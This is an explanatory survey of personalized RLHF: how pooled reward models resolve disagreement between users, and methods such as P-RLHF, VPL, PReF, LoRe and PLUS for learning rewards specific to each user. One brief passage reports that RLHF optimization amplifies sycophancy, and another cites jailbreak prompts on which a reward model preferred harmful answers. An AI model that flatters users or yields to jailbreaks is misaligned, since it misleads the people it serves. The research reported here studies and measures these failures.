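# Personalized RLHF: learning a reward model for each user

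## One reward model for everyone, and what it does to disagreement

Personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback (personalized RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models whose answers depend on the preferences of the person asking. In standard RLHF, which these methods modify, developers pool many people's judgments of a model's answers and train the model toward whatever the pool favours. Pooling works well where people agree. But when one person wants a long, careful explanation and another wants two blunt sentences, the model is still trained to a single standard. The mathematics of the training method determines how the disagreement is resolved, usually without anyone having decided it.

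### The training pipeline

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: getting a language model that can already follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use RLHF mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

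The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. The reward model is typically a copy of the starting language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. To connect those numbers to people's choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

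P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

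In the last step the language model, now called the policy, trains to produce answers with high reward. It also pays a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it has seen. The policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution:

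π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The smaller β is, the faster the factor grows.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. This gave them a loss for training the policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model, but it has the same target as the method that trains one first, and it makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

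### Vote shares, and what the policy step does to them

Nothing in these formulas refers to the person who made the choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, who proposed an early personalized method called P-RLHF, wrote the omission out as an assumption. For every user u,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, u) = P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)

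Some researchers think using one reward model for everyone may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where the aim is to find what people have in common, but undesirable for things like writing style.

Annotators disagree with each other. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), individual labelers matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common label out of three matched them 77% of the time. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Averaging is the right way to handle mistakes and hard judgments, but the Bradley-Terry fit treats real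 differences in taste the same way.

Suppose a fraction p of the labels on one pair of answers favour y₁. The likelihood is highest when σ(reward gap) = p, so the fitted probability equals the share of labels, and the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Li and colleagues prove this as a lemma and describe the result as majority voting. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the reward model keeps a 70–30 split as 70–30 instead of discarding the minority. The lemma also assumes the reward model can give every answer any score. In practice, most InstructGPT comparisons had a single label, so any "share" comes from the network generalizing across similar pairs.

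The policy step can amplify a majority preference until the minority's answer almost disappears. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer a long answer and 30 prefer a short one. The reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy favours the long one by e^(0.85/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the answer that 30 users prefer. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the odds are only 5.4 to 1, and with β = 1 they are 7 to 3, matching the original vote. How often the policy gives the minority's answer therefore depends on β, a tuning constant meant to keep the policy close to its starting point.

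Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They note that with no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the policy give the majority's answer every time. At β = 0.1 the same split would widen only to about 60–40, so narrow majorities are less of a worry than solid ones. With the penalty, the policy is guaranteed to reproduce the reward model's vote shares only if β = 1 and the starting model finds all answers equally likely, which no real language model does. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, the starting probabilities were often close to 0 or 1 while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate, so the starting model can outweigh the reward model's preferences in either direction.

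*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same analysis to flattery. If an unwanted trait is overrepresented among the high-reward answers, stronger optimization makes it more common, so a small error in the reward model can lead to a large one in the policy.

Making the policy keep the vote shares would help the minority, but users would get their preferred answer less often on average. Xiao and colleagues derived a different penalty that preserves the shares in theory, and in their experiments it cut the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% to 41%. In the 70–30 example, a policy that matched the shares perfectly would give every user the long answer 70% of the time, whatever they wanted. The 30 users in the minority would get their preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. The average user would get theirs 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with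 70% if the policy always gave the long answer. To give all 100 users the answer they prefer, the policy needs information about which user is asking.

A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how badly the minority can fare. They took the ten busiest annotators in a summarization dataset and relabelled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Standard DPO, with no information about users, then ranked the pairs correctly 75% of the time for the seven but only 25% of the time for the three, half the accuracy of random guessing. Real tastes are rarely this opposed, so this is close to a worst case.

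### More than two answers: the Borda count

The reward model can match the vote share for a single pair of answers, but with three or more answers it often cannot match the shares for every pair at once, because it gives each answer only one number.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

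*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, but the predictions for individual pairs can be quite wrong.

For example, let 60 users rank three answers X, Y, Z in that order, and let 40 rank them Y, Z, X. If every pair comes up equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives:

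| Pair | Actual share | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so Y gets the highest reward even though 60 of the 100 users prefer X to it. So this isn't majority rule either. Without Z in the pool, X would win. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring "breadth of acceptability", because it rewards the compromise that few people object to. Critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

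The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To put numbers on their case, suppose 80 of 100 users are well off and find the information a minor nuisance, so leaving it out is worth 1 point to each of them. For the other 20, it may decide whether they can afford college, so including it is worth 10 points to each. Including it is then worth 200 points in total, and leaving it out is worth 80. But a comparison records only which answer a person chose, so the vote is 80 to 20 for leaving it out, and that answer gets the higher Borda count and the higher reward. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy would be about a million times as likely to omit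 the grant as to mention it.

The same authors warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so it isn't obvious that intensity should always win. Even if it should, they prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, however many it gets. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a case where each person supplies one comparison. A population that is indifferent between two answers then looks exactly like one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, provided the dataset records which labels came from the same person.

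As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces the single reward for each answer with a distribution of rewards. A wide spread is a sign that people disagree or that they judged by different criteria. The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version attributed 53% of the variation in reward to the text itself when trained on the combined labels, compared with 89% on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% on the harmlessness labels alone. The lower figure for the combined labels shows that it detected the hidden conflict. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Scoring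 each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 68% to 66%.

This is a good way to find out that people disagree, but it doesn't help much with serving them, because the distribution doesn't show who prefers what. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot accurately predict the reward for a particular user. In the 70–30 example, it could detect the split but not predict whether the next person wants the long answer.

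### Letting the reward depend on the user

The InstructGPT researchers already saw the problem in 2022. They wrote that no system could suit everyone at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. Personalized RLHF takes this down to the individual. It replaces r(x, y) with a user-specific reward r(x, y, u), and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

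P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u))

This small change to the formula lets two users give the same answer different scores, and a policy that also takes u as input can write the long answer for one and the short answer for the other.

A reward model for one user is hard to train because one person provides so little data. A pooled model can learn from all 112,000 training comparisons in the standard public dataset that Xiao and colleagues used, while a model for one user has only that user's choices. PRISM, which Li and colleagues in 2024 called the largest public preference dataset of its kind, covers 1,500 people and 8,011 conversations, or a little over five conversations each. (The annotators in Li and colleagues' length simulation averaged more than 2,300 comparisons each, far more than any ordinary user will provide.) Individual choices are also noisy. If someone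 picks the shorter answer three times out of five, that could be a taste for brevity or it could be chance. A workable method therefore has to learn from many people how preferences tend to vary, then use a handful of one user's choices to work out where that user falls.

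## The first personalized methods, 2023–2024

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) works around the shortage of data per user by letting people state their preferences, so the system never has to learn them. Users choose one preference from each of three opposed pairs, which gives eight possible combinations. An answer can suit an elementary school student or only a PhD student in the field, be concise or comprehensive, and be friendly or unfriendly.

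### Personalized Soups: averaging policies on request

The researchers trained one policy for each of the six preferences. They took Tulu-7B, a small open language model, and 10,000 prompts, generated pairs of answers with a larger Tulu model, and asked GPT-4 which answer in each pair better fitted a given preference. GPT-4's choices stood in for human ones throughout training. When a user asks for, say, simple, concise and friendly answers, the system combines the three matching policies:

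π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + w₃π₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The sum is over the networks' parameters, not their outputs, so the result is a single model of ordinary size. An average of three networks isn't guaranteed to behave like a blend of them, but earlier work had found that averaging models often combines their abilities, and all six policies here started from the same model.

The attraction is the saving in training. With n opposed pairs there are 2n preferences but 2ⁿ combinations. For three pairs that is six policies against eight combinations, which hardly matters, but ten pairs need 20 policies and make 1,024 combinations. The main rival in the experiments was a single policy with the user's three preferences written into its prompt, trained on the average of three reward scores and on all eight combinations. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, they retrained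 this prompted baseline on 16 combinations, while Soups needed only two new policies. GPT-4 then preferred Soups in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. (The saving assumes that the prompted baseline must see every combination in training. A language model that reads its instructions might manage some unseen ones, and the experiments don't test this.)

The main evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts and eight simulated users, one for each combination of preferences. A judge compared two answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the answer that did better overall won. GPT-4 judged every comparison, and 24 crowdworkers judged a smaller set. Averaged over all rival methods, GPT-4 put Soups first with a win rate of 55.2%, against 52.5% for the prompted baseline. The crowdworkers reversed the order, with 58.7% for the prompted baseline and 55.3% for Soups. Averaging parameters takes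 less compute to extend than training one policy on prompts, but it isn't clear that it gives better answers. Both judges preferred Soups to the original Tulu model given the preferences in its prompt and no further training, with win rates of 55% from GPT-4 and 62.5% from the crowdworkers.

Some of the merged policies worked poorly. One was prompted for a simple, informative and unfriendly answer on whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, but its answer ended with a friendly offer to help with anything else.

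Personalized Soups does not learn a reward model for individual users. Users have to know what they want, be able to say it, and find it in a fixed set of preferences. If someone dislikes being lectured, or wants the conclusion before the reasons, a developer has to add that preference and train a policy for it before the method can help.

### P-RLHF: a stored vector for each user

P-RLHF, by Li and colleagues, stores a vector for each person in the training data and learns it from that person's choices, instead of relying on a predefined list of preferences. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. P-RLHF puts a few extra lists in front that don't correspond to any word, and training adjusts them along with the model. Most of the experiments used ten of these artificial tokens per user. If the user has written something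 about themselves, that text also goes in front of the prompt.

There are two main versions. In the individual version, a user's vector is a common vector plus a personal offset. In the cluster version, it is a weighted mix of K vectors that all users share, so with K = 10 the model only has to learn ten weights from each person's choices. The cluster version suits people who have supplied little data, provided their tastes are mixtures of a few common ones.

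The loss extends DPO. Write y₁ for the answer the user chose, and define the reward gap that the policy implies for user u as

m(u) = β log[π(y₁ | x, u) / π_start(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x, u) / π_start(y₂ | x)]

The loss on one preference pair is then

−α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(0))

The term with m(u) trains the policy to predict the choice given this user's vector. The term with m(0) uses the same pair but replaces the user's vector with a generic one, which is trained on everyone's choices and used for new users. The researchers usually set α = 0.5. With α = 1, which removes the generic term, accuracy on known users rose from 91% to 94%, but accuracy on new users fluctuated widely during training.

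These accuracies come from the summary-length simulation, in which ordinary DPO had ranked only 25% of the minority's pairs correctly. P-RLHF ranked 94% correctly for the minority and 89% for the majority. The trained policy wrote long summaries for the majority and empty ones for the minority, who preferred short summaries. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the correct optimum, because if someone always prefers the shorter text, the best text has length zero. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the policy had extrapolated from the preference for shorter text. This convincingly demonstrates that the vector carries a preference, but it is also a warning, since a real person who likes short summaries doesn't want an empty one.

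In the simulation, the stored vector gave no advantage for annotators outside the training set. P-RLHF was right about them 55% of the time, the same as ordinary DPO. The cluster version needed more shared vectors than there were tastes. Its accuracy on known users was 73% with K = 2 shared vectors and 91% with K = 5.

Li and colleagues then reused the Soups data, treating each of the six preferences as one user without showing the model the preference's wording. GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's answers to those of the original Tulu model 70% of the time, even though Tulu's prompt stated the preference. However, each of these "users" had supplied more than 8,000 comparisons.

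### PRISM: a first test with real people

For data closer to real use, they turned to PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. Its participants, who came from 75 countries, described themselves, stated what they valued in an AI model and wrote standing instructions for it. They then held conversations in which several models, picked at random from a pool that included GPT-4, answered every message. Participants rated each answer and chose the best one to continue from. PRISM therefore records who made each choice, which most preference datasets don't, and what that person said they wanted.

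Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 6,431 of these choices. They compared P-RLHF with an ordinary DPO model that also received each participant's written profile, so any advantage should come from information that isn't in the profile. The three versions of P-RLHF had win rates of 62% to 66% against ordinary DPO.

This is weak evidence. The test covered 76 samples from 20 users, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good systems would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 users were new to the model, which had only the generic vector for them, so their own stored preferences can't explain any improvement. The judge was GPT-4o playing each user based on their profile and their other choices, so the result depends on how accurately it imitated that person. The test is also noisy. A version of P-RLHF without the written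 profiles had a win rate of 51% on the 20 users and 65% on a larger sample of 70.

### Variational preference learning: inferring the vector

Users who arrive after training have no stored vector. In variational preference learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues replaced the stored vectors with an encoder, a network that infers a user's vector from a few of their choices. A new user can then get a personalized reward by answering a handful of questions, without any retraining.

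The encoder outputs a probability distribution over user vectors, because two or three choices are usually compatible with several kinds of person. In practice this is a bell curve for each number in the vector, with a mean and a variance. The system draws a vector z from the distribution and passes it to the reward model, which scores an answer as r(x, y, z). Training maximizes

average of log P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, z) − λ × KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

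Here y₁ is again the chosen answer, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is the prior, the distribution the system assumes before it has seen any choices. The log-probability term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with the user vector z added, and it is high when the reward model predicts what the user chose. The KL term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior, so a user's vector should depart from the default only as far as their choices justify. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every set of choices its own region of the space, and the reward model might then handle a new user's choices badly. With λ = 1, the objective is a lower bound on the probability of the choices averaged over all possible user vectors. It would be better to maximize that probability directly, but calculating it takes too much computation.

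Training one policy for many users is also difficult because comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced rewards of vastly different sizes. If one user's rewards run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, a policy trained on both will mostly serve the second. They replace the raw reward with the probability that the user prefers the answer to an alternative, averaged over a sample of alternatives. This average is in effect a Borda count for a single person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

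VPL also uses the distribution over z to choose which questions to ask a user. A question that everyone answers the same way gives no information about the user, so VPL picks the set of questions whose answers should narrow the distribution most (formally, the set whose answers have the greatest mutual information with z). In a simulated control task, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. The researchers tested the rescaling and the choice of questions only on simulated robots. For language, they trained reward models but no policy.

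### What counts as a user in UF-P

For their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues needed a dataset in which people disagree. Few were available in 2024, so they made one from UltraFeedback. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes UltraFeedback as containing answers from four randomly chosen models to each of about 64,000 instructions, with GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In the personalized version, UF-P, each "user" represents one of these attributes and always prefers the answer that scores higher on it. UF-P-2 has the helpfulness and honesty users, and UF-P-4 has all four.

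The researchers also removed pairs that all users agreed on. *CoPL* (2025), a later paper on personalized reward models, describes the same filter. The filter left about 4,000 pairs per user in UF-P-2 and 7,500 in UF-P-4.

With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL had a held-out accuracy of 74.8% on UF-P-2, against 49.8% for a population reward. The filter fixes the population reward's score in advance. If two users disagree on every pair, a reward that ignores the user must be right for one and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% however good it is. The result does show that the encoder can use eight choices to tell two artificial users apart, and that the reward model can use that information. On UF-P-4, where some users agree on some pairs, the gap was smaller, 61.5% against 53.5%.

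The labels are also noisy. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often gave both answers in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, and that its preferences matched people's only 59–68% of the time. A method that predicts UF-P perfectly would have learned how GPT-4 uses four scoring scales rather than the tastes of four people.

The paper's table of training settings lists the weight λ on the KL term as 0 for UF-P. The language result therefore comes from an encoder trained with no penalty for departing from the prior.

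### Posterior collapse and the swapped user

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran VPL on two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the KL term switched on at three small weights. In every run on UF-P-4, the encoder gave practically the same output whatever choices it received, and the reward model behaved like a population reward. This failure, called posterior collapse, has long been known in other variational autoencoders, but Kim and Kim say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

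The objective makes this collapse possible. The reward model receives the full text of the prompt and answers, so it can predict many choices reasonably well without information about the user. Early in training, the user vector is mostly noise, and ignoring it barely raises the loss. Once the reward model ignores the vector, any departure from the prior adds to the KL penalty without improving predictions, so the loss is lowest when the encoder outputs the prior for every user. Kim and Kim measured the collapse by the share of "active units", the numbers in the vector that vary noticeably from user to user. For VPL on UF-P-4, that share was 0% on both models at all three weights.

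Their remedy starts from an imaginary opposite. Take a user's choices and swap the chosen and rejected answer in every pair. The result is a fictitious person who disagrees with the original about everything. In a run on a toy dataset where VPL hadn't collapsed, the encoder's mean for the swapped user was close to the original mean with its sign reversed, while the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, swapping changed nothing. So Kim and Kim added a loss that rewards the healthy pattern:

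½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the encoder's mean, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the variances match. If the encoder's output doesn't depend on its input, both users get the same mean and the first part of the loss is at its maximum.

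The complete method has two more components. One reshapes the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution. It splits the encoder's additional output into a part that reverses when the choices are swapped, which shifts the vector, and a part that stays the same, which stretches it. The other lets the user vector rescale the representation of each answer inside the reward model, so that an uninformative vector has little effect. The held-out accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B were:

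| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population reward | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided method | 63.7% | 62.2% |

VPL's 62.7% here and the 74.8% reported by Poddar and colleagues come from different tests. Kim and Kim's version of UF-P has 27,818 training samples per type of user, several times as many as Poddar's, and they don't describe removing pairs on which the users agree. The population reward scores 62.6% on UF-P-2, which would be impossible if the two users disagreed on every pair. So there must be many pairs where knowing the user doesn't help, and this shrinks the measured benefit of any personalized method. It probably also makes collapse more likely, because a reward model that ignores the user does better on such data. The two papers also use different values of λ and different language models, so only comparisons within each paper are safe.

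In Kim and Kim's experiments, the gain of about five points on UF-P-4 was consistent across both models. The UF-P-2 result is more puzzling, because VPL did no better than the population reward even though it hadn't collapsed and 91% of its units were active. A user vector can vary from person to person without containing anything the reward model can use, so avoiding collapse is necessary but doesn't guarantee an improvement over the population reward.

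It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the swap loss itself. Removing it lowered the 3B model's score by three points. On the 8B model, removing it while keeping the other two components lowered the score by only 0.1 points, although the flexible distribution also uses the swapped choices.

*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, treats collapse as a known limitation of VPL and adopts the swap-guided loss. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports "posterior collapse" in VPL, but it uses the term for a different fault, in which the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down in two simulated control tasks.

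The swap-guided method's accuracy still depends on how many choices each user has made. The main experiments supplied up to eight per user. When Kim and Kim cut this to between two and four on the 3B model, accuracy on UF-P-4 fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, about one point above that of the population reward.

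## Personalizing from a few answers, and tests on real people, 2025–2026

Several methods from 2025 describe a user more simply than VPL's encoder does. They assume that everyone shares a small set of reward functions and differs only in how much weight they give each one. Recommender systems have long used the same idea. Once a method has the shared functions, it only needs to estimate a few weights from a new user's answers.

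### A user as a handful of weights

With J shared functions φ₁ to φ_J, the user-specific reward is

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

where only the weights w depend on the user. Suppose φ₁ measures thoroughness and φ₂ brevity, and two answers score (2, 0) and (0, 1). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives them rewards of 1.6 and 0.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance of preferring the first at σ(1.4), or 80%. For a user with weights (0.1, 0.9), the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9 and the chance is 33%. Nobody has to name the functions in advance, as Personalized Soups required. Training finds the functions and the weights together from the recorded choices.

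*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF. The researchers found that training the functions and the weights together is unstable, partly because doubling every function and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of who preferred what by a few dominant patterns, and then penalizes large weights. The decomposition requires many people to judge the same pairs. PRISM lacks that overlap, so the researchers used language models to simulate the annotators, and PReF's results on PRISM are for these simulated people.

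For a new user the shared functions stay fixed, and finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression. PReF also chooses which questions to ask. Let d be the difference between two answers' scores on the shared functions. The next question is the pair with the largest value of

dᵀH⁻¹d, where H = Σ p(1 − p) d_s d_sᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer in each, and c comes from the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the earlier questions revealed about each combination of weights. If a user has only compared formal answers with informal ones, the next question might compare a short answer with a long one. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

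Shenfeld and colleagues then tried PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to their weights, without knowing that the comparison had changed. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The shared functions came entirely from simulated users with traits such as a preference for long or short answers, so it is encouraging that they carried over to real people at all.

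The study doesn't show that the adapted answers suited each volunteer's own preferences. For example, if most people like slightly shorter answers than GPT-4o's default, an adapted answer could win just by being shorter. The study could have tested for this by also showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related method, *LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling). It passes each answer through an existing reward model, takes the 4,096 numbers that the model computes just before its final score, and learns a linear map from these to a few shared reward functions. Because the map works on any text, LoRe can learn from data in which no two people judged the same pair. A user's weights on the shared functions can't be negative and must add up to 1, so LoRe needs separate functions for two people with opposite tastes and can't give them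 the same function with opposite signs.

### PLUS: a written profile in place of a vector

A list of weights means little to the person it describes. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replace it with a short text. Their method, PLUS, has a summarizer, which is a language model that reads a user's past conversations and writes a profile z, and a reward model that reads the profile before scoring an answer. No one writes model profiles for the summarizer to copy. Instead, reinforcement learning gives it the reward

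log σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

where y₁ is the answer the user chose. This is close to zero when the profile leads the reward model to a confident correct prediction, and strongly negative when the prediction is confidently wrong. The reward model then trains on the new profiles, and the two take turns.

A toy dataset of cat lovers and dog lovers shows why the summarizer needs training. An untrained summarizer wrote that a user liked "short, factual information", which was true of the examples but useless for predicting the next choice. After training, its profile mentioned cats. When Nam and colleagues switched to users who preferred birds or rabbits, PLUS still reached 94% held-out accuracy, while VPL fell to 45%. On UF-P-2, a dataset of artificial users who value helpfulness or honesty, PLUS reached 69%, against 58% for both a population reward model and VPL. A reward model given each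 user's actual values also scored 69%.

PRISM was much harder. The reward models trained on 1,000 of its participants, and Nam and colleagues tested them on new conversations with those people and on 308 people they had never seen:

| Reward model | Known users | New users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population reward | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
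| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Given the user's own stated priorities | 62.6% | 62.3% |

For known users, PLUS beat the population reward by three points, but it beat distributional preference learning, which also uses no information about the user, by only one. With about 1,000 test pairs, a one-point difference could easily be chance. For new users, PLUS did worse than both methods. Even adding what people said they cared about to the reward model's input didn't help with new users.

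The most quoted result for PLUS is that GPT-4o's answers with the profile beat its default answers 72% of the time. A reward model given each user's stated priorities, not a person, judged those answers, and the last row of the table shows that such a model correctly predicts new users' real choices only 62% of the time.

Another test provides better evidence for the profiles. GPT-4o had to guess which of two answers a PRISM participant had chosen, and for new users, adding the profile raised its accuracy from 66% to 72%. However, the stronger GPT-4.1 was right 74% of the time with or without the profile. GPT-4o's gain may have come from general hints about what makes an answer good, since PLUS profiles tend to mention qualities most people want, such as clear explanations and balance.

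### How much disagreement there is to learn

How much personalization can help depends on the data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and measured how often the users in each one disagreed. Users disagreed on every pair in P-SOUPS, which was built from the opposed preferences of Personalized Soups, and on 87% of pairs in Personal-LLM, where eight existing reward models stand in for users. The third dataset had five real annotators of Reddit summaries, who disagreed on 49% of pairs. Majority voting already predicted each of these annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time.

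Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where the gap between methods reached 36% when users disagreed strongly. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about the same, including the population reward. Dong and colleagues point out that people's inconsistency also limits how much personalization can help. If someone would reverse a fifth of their choices on another day, no reward model can predict those choices reliably. Simulated users are easier to learn than people because their preferences don't change from day to day.

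The simplest approach, a separate reward model for each user, came second overall. A reward-model version of P-RLHF beat it by up to 6%. Individual models were the best at protecting users who disagreed with the majority. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the P-RLHF version only partly captured that user's preferences. But the datasets had five to eight users and tens of thousands of samples, so each individual model had plenty of data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that individual models did badly with only a few answers per person and needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to match it.

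Fine-tuning a reward model for one user can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained to recognize safe and well-reasoned answers, fine-tuned a copy for each user, and ran the copies on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher. Scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The drop was substantial on the two synthetic datasets, whose users differed most from the majority, and slight on the Reddit data. The experiment covered only individual reward models, not methods with shared functions, and didn't test whether a policy trained on the damaged models would behave less safely.

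Researchers still do much of their testing on artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests personalized reward models on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its users from a question-answering dataset, but Gemini-3-Flash wrote the answers, one that follows each user's rubric and one that breaks it. The best reward model, working without a user profile, picked the answer that follows the rubric at most 75.9% of the time in any of three subject areas.

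### A formatting error and a missing signal

LoRe had seemed to show that the approach works on real people. Bose and colleagues reported a held-out accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a population reward. Accuracy was just as high for new users, who supplied fewer than four training examples each on average. On Reddit summaries judged by 40 human annotators, they reported a gain of three to six points.

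In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe's released code and traced the PRISM result to a formatting error. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could spot the chosen answer by its punctuation, in both the training and test data. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that LoRe builds on.

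Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the error also affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, since the published figure for PRISM was 71%, not 98%. Eldagla and colleagues didn't repeat the Reddit experiment, so its smaller gains are neither confirmed nor refuted.

Their own method, reward basis decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

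w_u = w̄ + δ_u

w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative. The fit penalizes the size of each part separately. After training, setting every δ_u to zero leaves a population reward with the same shared functions, and the loss of accuracy measures what the user-specific terms contributed. This is much fairer than comparing a personalized model with an off-the-shelf one, because training on a new dataset can improve the shared part of a reward model, and that improvement is easy to mistake for personalization.

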